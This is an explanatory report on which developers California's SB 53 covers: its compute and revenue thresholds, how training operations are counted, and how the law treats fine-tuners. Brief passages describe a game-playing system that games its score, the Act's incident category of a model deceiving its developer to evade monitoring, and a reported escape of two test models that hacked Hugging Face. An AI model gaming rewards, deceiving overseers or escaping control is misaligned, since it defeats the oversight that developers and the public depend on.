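# Which AI developers California's SB 53 covers: the compute and revenue thresholds

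## What do the thresholds decide, and what must each tier of developer do?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers the largest AI models and the companies that build them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act mostly requires disclosure. Developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model, but they must publish certain documents, report serious incidents to the state and leave their safety staff free to raise concerns.

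A company's duties under SB 53 depend on its computing power and revenue. A company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and has a basic set of duties. If it and its affiliates (roughly, the companies under the same control) together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more duties. The Act has no name for a company that meets the compute test but not the revenue test, so this report uses "smaller frontier developer".

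Revenue matters only once a company has crossed the compute threshold, because the Act defines a large frontier developer as a kind of frontier developer. A company that sells $100 billion of goods a year has no duties under the Act if its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A startup with no sales still has the basic duties if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature says that legislation should track the frontier of AI research and alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Act treats being small and being behind the frontier separately. The compute threshold exempts any company behind the frontier, even a very rich one, while the revenue threshold reduces the duties of a small company at the frontier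 without exempting it. The Legislature treated these thresholds as a starting point, conceding in another finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the design choices California still faces as it implements the Act. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, the governor said in December 2026 that he would use an executive order to prepare state agencies for new AI safety bills, which the Legislature has not yet passed.

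### What the compute test measures

The test applies only to a "foundation model", which the Act defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The large language models behind chatbots easily meet this definition. A film recommender trained on one streaming service's viewing records does not, because its data is narrow and it does one job, so the Act would not cover it however much computing power its training used.

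Such a model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text or other data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scored.

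An AI system trained to maximize a score can behave in ways its developers did not intend. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis legislators had in the bill's last days, describes a well-known case from Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic. A system he was training to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

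The Act counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the next section explains what goes into the count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. The Act also counts integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the count by switching to whole-number arithmetic. A foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model". The Act counts operations because, according to the committee's analysis, progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources in training, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computing.

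10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people alive each did one sum every second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. At 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip, one chip would need about 3,200 years, and 20,000 chips running together continuously would need about 58 days. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold one tenth as high, 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

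The chip example also shows the difference between a total and a speed. The Act's 10^26 is a total, and the statute does not say "per second". Training with half as many chips takes twice as long, but the count stays the same, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by training slowly. The committee's analysis wrongly defines FLOP as "floating-point operations per second" in its account of SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Taken literally, that definition would make the threshold the speed of a hundred billion of the chips above running at once. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because engineers often write FLOPS, with a capital S, for a speed, while other writers use the same letters for a plain count. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, give the threshold in "FLOPS", though they plainly mean the total.

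### What each tier owes

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Job losses, biased outputs and faked videos fall outside the definition, however widespread.

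| Duty | Smaller frontier developer ($500 million or less) | Large frontier developer (more than $500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model and its uses | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
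| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | The same, plus nothing materially false or misleading about following its own framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging of safety staff and no retaliation against them; notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
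| Risk from internal use of models | No regular reports | Summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

A developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has not started a training run meant to do so, belongs to neither tier. The transparency reports, incident reports and framework all concern frontier models, so a frontier developer can release a small model without publishing anything about it under the Act.

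**Transparency reports.** The basic report gives the developer's website, contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer can therefore comply in full without telling the public whether it tested the model for catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must include risk assessments, though some summaries of the law obscure this. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, lists the assessments among the things that every frontier developer must report. Either kind of developer may put the information in a system card or model card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

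The duty arises when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside group mainly for development or evaluation does not count, and neither does using it in-house. The Act covers in-house use separately, but only for large developers.

The heaviest duty, which falls only on large frontier developers, is to publish a framework setting out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, what it does once a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and its security against theft of unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the chance that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The Act does not prescribe how a company must address these topics,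 so an undemanding framework could in principle satisfy the law. But the company must follow the framework it publishes or risk a civil penalty, which the Act imposes only on large frontier developers. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency's page on the law, links to a portal that accepts the summaries and incident reports.

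Both tiers have the same duty to report incidents, because the statute places it on "a frontier developer" and doesn't mention revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins, however, describe it as a duty for large developers. It is less clear how the 24-hour rule for urgent notices relates to the 15-day rule for ordinary reports. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) treats the urgent notice as a faster version of the 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the statute sends it to whatever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the two duties as separate, so that a developer alerts law enforcement first and still has 15 days to file with the Office of Emergency Services. The committee's reading seems better. The 15-day rule does open with the words "subject to" the 24-hour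 one, which gives some support to the view that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, but the Office of Emergency Services might then never receive reports of the most serious incidents.

What counts as a critical safety incident is a short list:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
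- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The bar for mandatory disclosure is high. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the Act did not require OpenAI to disclose this, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The thresholds determine which companies must report, but even a company well above both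 may lawfully keep some serious incidents to itself.

**Whistleblowers.** These rules are in the state's Labor Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, has the full enacted text. No frontier developer may use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or punish one for doing so. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a small part of any company's staff. Contractors are not included because late amendments removed them, according to the committee's analysis. Other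 California law still protects employees outside this group. A large frontier developer must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who reported each month on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

The Act's employee protections also cover dangers from smaller models, because their definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models in general, whereas the rules on reports and frameworks refer to frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer who sees a catastrophic danger in one of the company's models is therefore protected even if that model took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Act does not protect employees of companies that have never crossed that threshold.

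## What counts towards the 10^26 operations?

Section 22757.11(i) of California's Business and Professions Code defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with a quantity of computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That quantity "shall include" the computing for the first training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The Act does not set a method for counting operations. The California Department of Technology, which must review the definition every year, repeats it on the page where it invited comments but gives no method there either.

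The simplest case is a company that trains its own model from scratch, since models built on another company's model raise problems of their own. Even that company has to settle several questions that the two sentences leave open, and some of the answers can determine whether its model exceeds 10^26 operations.

### The wording

A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations falls outside the definition, which requires "greater than" that number, but nobody can measure a training run precisely enough for this to matter. The lack of any margin of error matters more, because a developer whose best estimate is 9.9 × 10^25 has a frontier model if that estimate is 2% too low.

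The Act counts "integer or floating-point operations", so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a more precise 32-bit one. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of precision typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. A company that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach 10^26 operations in about a quarter of the chip time that 32-bit arithmetic would take. Counting all operations equally has some justification, because the same study reports that a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same number of operations.

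"The original training run" is pretraining. The words after it add later stages of training, and "subsequent" has no time limit. By contrast, Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". Under California's law, a developer that releases a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and keeps training it must add the later operations to the total.

SB 53 lists the training stages after the verb "include," which in statutes usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. The listed stages are therefore probably a minimum, which gives some support for counting other computing, such as the computing used to make the training data.

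### Estimating the count

Developers have two standard ways to estimate training compute. One works from the design of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. When a model processes a token, in what engineers call a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, adds the two passes to get six operations per parameter for each token.

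Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13), or about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many large models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters active for a given token. A model with two trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active at a time, therefore takes the same number of operations to train on 45 trillion tokens.

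The formula leaves out some operations, mainly the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. A correction of the same proportion would take a model from 9.5 × 10^25 to just over 10^26.

The formula counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, even though chips do them together in one step. Epoch AI also counts them as two in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because chip makers' specifications usually do. The Act does not specify how to count them. A developer could halve its total by counting each pair as one operation, but the industry normally counts two when measuring training runs, so a regulator would have good reason to reject the result.

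Designs that avoid multiplication are harder cases. BitNet, an experimental type of model, replaces most multiplications with additions of very small whole numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula might fall to as low as 0.16 for such a model. But they derived that figure from energy use, and the Act's threshold is a number of operations. Each addition still counts as one operation, so dropping the multiplications would cut the total by about half at most.

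The other standard method works from the hardware:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run actually achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 20,000 of them run at 40% utilisation, they do 8 × 10^18 operations per second together and need about 145 days to reach 10^26. (The 58 days in the earlier example assumed full speed.)

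The weak point of this method is utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining. Over Epoch's range, the same 20,000 chips would need 165 to 386 days to reach 10^26 operations. A developer can make a far better estimate from its own logs, but an outsider who knows only how many chips a company owns and how long it used them can't say with confidence whether a model exceeds the threshold.

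Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend reporting both results and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to count operations under the EU's law, but expect an estimate accurate to within 30%. With a 30% margin of error, a model reported at 8 × 10^25 operations could have used as many as 1.04 × 10^26, which is above SB 53's threshold.

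Developers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then compute them again when they need them. Doing this throughout adds roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight and would turn a run of 8 × 10^25 operations into one of about 1.07 × 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published by an industry body that several leading AI developers support, excludes this repeated work because it doesn't improve the model's abilities. The European Commission excludes it too. SB 53 refers to the computing power "used" in training and has no such exception, so taken literally it covers every operation the chips performed. Excluding the repeats is still the more sensible reading, because otherwise two identical models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold just because one company's chips had more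 memory.

### When reinforcement learning takes a model over the line

The Act counts operations used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold when reinforcement learning is two thirds complete.

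The company may become a frontier developer much earlier than that. The definition in section 22757.11(h) includes a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only later, it became one at the latest when it began that stage intending to go past 10^26. The model itself becomes a frontier model only when its total passes 10^26 operations. The company could release the pretrained version without a transparency report, but it would have to publish one when it released the finished version.

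Until recently, counting the compute used after pretraining would hardly have mattered. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler judged that fine-tuning took so little compute compared with pretraining that including it would barely change the total. Erben and colleagues put one fine-tuning stage of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of its pretraining compute. They also report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model designed to reason step by step, used about 20% of its compute after pretraining, a shift they say they would not have expected a year earlier.

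Companies have since increased the training they do after pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the SemiAnalysis newsletter, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved only through later training, with more and more reinforcement learning. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as its predecessor but used 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and that training after pretraining took more computing than pretraining. This is a secondhand account from a vendor's blog, but if it is right, the later training more than doubled the number of operations counted for that model.

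Experiments on small models give some idea of how a developer might best divide its compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to many training runs and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of all compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Extending that trend to models hundreds of times larger would be a mistake. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining keeps the largest share, and the share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute and then falls. Leading developers publish little about how they divide their compute, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the available data on scaling up reinforcement learning thin.

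The 27% share in the worked example is therefore plausible, though nobody outside a company can check the real figure. If later training takes a fifth of the total, a model becomes a frontier model once its pretraining passes 8 × 10^25 operations, or 5 × 10^25 if later training takes half.

Reinforcement learning also makes the chip-based estimate less reliable. Epoch AI assumes only 5% to 20% utilisation during this stage, because the model spends much of the time writing answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. On 20,000 H100s, the 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining would take 116 days at 40% utilisation, while the much smaller reinforcement learning stage would take 174 days at 10%. A developer that applied the 40% figure to the whole period would estimate 2 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the true total.

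### What the text leaves unsettled

The European Commission's guidelines give the most detailed official answers to the remaining questions. They have no force in California and are not binding even in the EU, where only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They are still useful for comparison, as are the recommendations of the industry body and the researchers. The Commission starts from a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test, which would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the current state of that model.

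| Type of computing | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs and experiments | Leave out if the only benefit was what people learned | Leave out | Leave out |
| Answers generated during reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | No specific rule | Count |
| Generating synthetic data beforehand | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | No specific rule | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
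| Training a teacher model | Leave out | No specific rule | Leave out |
| Merged models | Count the training of all the combined weights | Count all of it if the parts then train together | Count a shared base once, then add each branch |
| Testing the model for dangers or flaws | Leave out | No specific rule | Leave out |

**Failed and exploratory runs.** Developers test ideas on smaller runs before a large one, and sometimes abandon a large run. The better reading of the Act excludes these runs, because the definition concerns the computing used to train one particular model and refers to "the original training run" in the singular. An abandoned run produced different weights, which the company threw away. The arguments for counting these runs are that they helped developers build the finished model and that the Act's list of what to include may not be complete. A run that crashes and resumes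 from a saved copy is different, because the training up to that copy is still part of the finished model's training.

Abandoning a run may also change the company's status. A company that starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start because it intends to pass the threshold. If it abandons the run at 5 × 10^25, it has not used the required amount and no longer intends to. Under the wording of section 22757.11(h), it then seems to stop being a frontier developer, unless another of its models qualifies.

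Probably the most important open question is whether the operations used to generate answers during reinforcement learning count, because they may be such a large share of the total. Generating an answer takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses that figure, and adds another two if a second copy of the model is used to check how far training has moved the model from where it began. Learning from the answer takes the usual six. If the developer trains on every answer and uses no second copy, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it trains on only one answer in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every six used for learning, or more than three quarters of the total.

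In the worked example, that difference determines whether the Act covers the model. If the company trains on one answer in ten and counts only the operations used to learn from those answers, its reinforcement learning count falls from 3 × 10^25 operations to about 0.7 × 10^25. The total falls to 8.7 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold, so the company does not have a frontier model.

The computing used to generate answers during reinforcement learning probably counts. The Act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which consists of making attempts and learning from them, and the learning can't happen without the attempts. A company could argue that generating an answer is the same activity as serving a customer, which everyone agrees is not training, but that argument is weak for this reason. Researchers also treat generation as part of the computing used for training. *Training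 Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes it in its training budgets, and Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the computing used for reinforcement learning into generating answers, updating the model and scoring the answers. The California State Assembly's privacy committee described the bill as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", and a count that left out most of the expense would fit badly with that aim.

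Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, an older system, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move, more than 500 times as many as the roughly 10^11 it used to learn from it. They would count both, because the games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

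**Synthetic data and teacher models.** Developers also use models to write training material in advance. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion active parameters write 50 trillion tokens, then keeps five trillion of them. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^25 operations, while training on the tokens it keeps takes only 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission would count all 4 × 10^25 operations unless the resulting data was publicly accessible. In the Commission's own example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find those 10.

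Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate training text with a model. They argue that a company can store the text and use it to train other models, as it could with a collection of books. It is also hard to tell which parts of a data set a model wrote, let alone how many drafts were rejected. They add that the rules should treat a company that makes such data itself the same as one that buys it.

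California's text can support either counting or excluding the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The word "include" could allow for that compute, and one could say that a company generates the text "for" the training run. But Recital 111 of the EU's law lists synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning, and California's legislators passed their definition a year after that law took effect, with a similar list that omits synthetic data. The omission makes it somewhat more likely that California's count excludes text generated in advance, though a cautious developer near the threshold would include it.

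In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The operations used to train the student certainly count towards the student's total. Those used to train the teacher almost certainly do not, because the student has its own weights and so is not a modified version of the teacher. It is less clear whether the operations used to run the teacher to produce those outputs count. Erben and colleagues would count them where the outputs are specific to that student's training, and the Commission's rule on non-public synthetic data also suggests counting them. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train a student, it is a frontier developer because of the teacher, but the student is probably not a frontier model.

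A developer can train several specialised versions of a model and then merge them, for example by averaging their weights. Suppose the shared base took 7 × 10^25 operations and each of three specialised versions took a further 1.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.15 × 10^26 if the base is counted once and all three versions are added, but 8.5 × 10^25 if only the base and one version are counted.

The higher figure fits the Act better, because all three branches were "subsequent" training of a preceding model and shaped the final weights. The argument for the lower figure is that merging usually improves a model much less than one would expect from the extra compute. Erben and colleagues accept that argument for mixture-of-experts models built from existing models, and would count only the compute of the largest one. They concede that this could let a company hide compute by combining one large model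 with many slightly smaller ones.

Some products only pass each request to one of several separate models. The Frontier Model Forum would count each model on its own. That is the natural approach, but critics could object that the Act defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system", a word that could cover a set of models working together.

Many products are a series of updates to the same underlying model. A company might pretrain a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then make three updates of 1.2 × 10^25 each. If each update starts from the previous one, the third brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, and the company has a frontier model. If each update starts from the base model instead, every updated version totals 8.2 × 10^25 and stays below the threshold, though the products might look much alike to customers.

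This follows from the reference to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", which ties each version to the one it came from. The sentence is meant to add later training to earlier training, so it would be pointless if, as a company might argue, each release were a new model with a count starting from zero. The Commission takes a broader view, treating everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model throughout its life. That leaves some doubt about whether versions that branched off separately from one base should share a single count, but California's wording doesn't seem to reach that far. The count does start again from zero when a company trains a new model from scratch.

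The Act doesn't define "material." It lists "other material modifications" after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may imply that those two also count only when they are material. Alternatively, "any subsequent fine-tuning" may mean all fine-tuning, with "material" limiting only the unnamed kinds of change. For a single small adjustment, the choice of reading makes little difference to the compute total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one late stage of training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model built on Llama, used about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 in that stage.

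Whether the adjustment in that example counts as material depends on whether the test is the computing it used or its effect on the model. It used a trivial amount of computing but had a small, noticeable effect, and other adjustments that use little computing can change a particular skill a great deal. The amount of computing is the better measure for counting operations, since a modification that adds almost nothing to the total can hardly affect whether the model passes the threshold. A developer that makes hundreds of small changes should still add them up.

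The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, uses a different expression, "substantially modified", for the changes that require a new transparency report. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough to require one. Courts usually assume that legislators who choose different words mean different things. A round of fine-tuning can therefore add to the count without requiring a new report. A change that gives a frontier model a dangerous new skill may require a report even if it adds almost nothing to the count.

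### Running a finished model

The Act counts the computing used to train a model, not to run it. A chatbot with a billion users may use far more computing in a year of answering questions than its developer used to train it, but none of that counts towards the threshold. The extra computing used when a company lets a model reason for longer, or has it write many answers and pick the best, doesn't count either. Erben and colleagues point out that such techniques can give a fairly small model abilities that would otherwise require a larger one, but they would also exclude this computing from a threshold that applies to developers.

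A company could make a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations considerably more capable in this way without bringing it any closer to 10^26. If the company then trains the model on its own best answers, that further training counts.

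## Is a company covered if it builds on another company's model?

Many companies take an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights, and train it further instead of training one from scratch. SB 53 has no separate rule for these companies, and there is no official guidance on how the Act applies to them. Whether they are covered depends on the definition of a frontier developer in section 22757.11(h), and for now any answer is an inference from its wording.

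### Whose operations count?

The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, "at least as much computing power" to train the model "as would meet the technical specifications" for a frontier model.

A company that trains its own model from scratch meets either both conditions or neither. When two companies have worked on a model, the one now training it may meet only one condition, because the model may have taken 2 × 10^26 operations in total while that company used only a tiny fraction of them.

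On a narrow reading, only the company's own computing operations count towards the condition about the person. The grammar supports this reading because "the person" must have used the computing power. If the model's total were enough, the words "has used" would be redundant, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet them. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

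On a broad reading, a company that further trains another company's model would count the computing power used in the original run toward its own total. This reading relies on the words "technical specifications", which refer to subdivision (i), where the count includes the original run. That subdivision refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring the same company to have trained it. The condition about the person would still serve to cover companies that are only partway through a training run.

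That purpose explains "intends to use" but not "has used", so the narrow reading fits the words better. The narrow reading also fits the Legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's main targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", which is a poor description of a company that downloads a finished model and adjusts it.

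Law firms' summaries of the Act don't settle the question. Goodwin quotes the condition about the model but not the one about the person. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* refers only to entities that "develop" such models. A post on LexBlog counts the operations in a model's "overall development and modification process", which seems to follow the broad reading. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute for each. This advice is sensible on either reading, but it doesn't address whose operations count.

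### Three cases

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The fine-tuning would take 100 H100 chips about 29 days at 40% utilisation and add 0.05% to the total. On the narrow reading, the company is not a frontier developer, because it has used only a thousandth of the threshold. On the broad reading, it is a frontier developer, because the original run counts and fine-tuning is a form of training.

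The broad reading would cover people and companies that the Legislature probably did not want to cover. A student who fine-tuned the same model for an afternoon on one chip would be a frontier developer. A bank with revenues of $10 billion that fine-tuned it to answer customers' questions would be a large frontier developer, and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The broad reading could exclude slight changes only through the word "material", which is undefined.

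The broad reading responds to a real concern. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the original developer's transparency report describes the model as it was before that change. If the company that fine-tuned it has no duties, nobody has to publish anything about the altered model. That is a good reason for the Legislature to regulate such companies, but weak evidence that SB 53 already does.

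Some customers fine-tune a model through its developer's online service, without holding the weights. The customer supplies the examples, and the training runs on the developer's computers. Under the EU's rules, the European Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model. California has no equivalent guidance, but it would be sensible to take the same approach and attribute the computing operations used in this training to the developer.

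Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company then trains it further with another 5 × 10^25. Neither amount passes the 10^26 threshold alone, but the total of 1.3 × 10^26 does. The second company is a frontier developer only on the broad reading, and the first is not one on either reading.

The company that published the weights is not a frontier developer on either reading, because the Act counts later modifications only if "the developer applies" them, and this company made none. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) omits this condition, referring only to modifications "applied to the model". Read literally, that wording means a company could become a frontier developer through someone else's modifications, without knowing about them.

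The case for the broad reading is strongest here. Under the narrow reading, a frontier model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report a critical safety incident. The company doing the later training also has access to substantial computing resources, since 5 × 10^25 operations would take 20,000 H100s about 72 days at 40% utilisation.

The wording still favours the narrow reading, which is also more practical. Under the broad reading, the later company would need to know how many operations the earlier one had used, and developers often keep that figure secret. The Act tells the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to aim for ones that let a company determine early and simply whether they apply. This supports the narrow reading only weakly, because the instruction concerns future changes to the law rather than the meaning of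 the present text.

Suppose two subsidiaries of the same parent each do half of a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each company counts only its own 6 × 10^25 operations, neither is a frontier developer. On the broad reading, both are frontier developers, because both trained a model whose total compute exceeds the threshold.

The Act counts affiliates' revenue in the revenue test but doesn't mention affiliates in the compute test, which suggests lawmakers left them out deliberately. The vetoed SB 1047 defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would have let the state treat the two subsidiaries as one, but SB 53 doesn't define the term.

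The Act would probably still cover the group. If the parent planned the run and directed both subsidiaries, it is fair to say that the parent "initiated" the training and "used" all of the computing power, just as a company uses the chips it rents from a cloud provider. A court could reach this result without accepting the broad reading, and would have good reason to, because otherwise any company could avoid the Act by setting up a few subsidiaries. The argument is weaker if the two subsidiaries really make their decisions separately.

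### Two laws with explicit rules for modifiers

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a company would have become the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version, lists the same number of operations but no minimum cost.

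Adding the cost condition would have made little difference. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours. That would cost less than $10 million only if each chip rented for less than 48 cents an hour.

SB 1047 also gave the original developer some responsibility for what others did with its model. The developer had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications, and take reasonable care that "derivatives" of the model did not pose unreasonable risks. But the definition of a derivative was oddly drafted. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have left out nearly every small modification.

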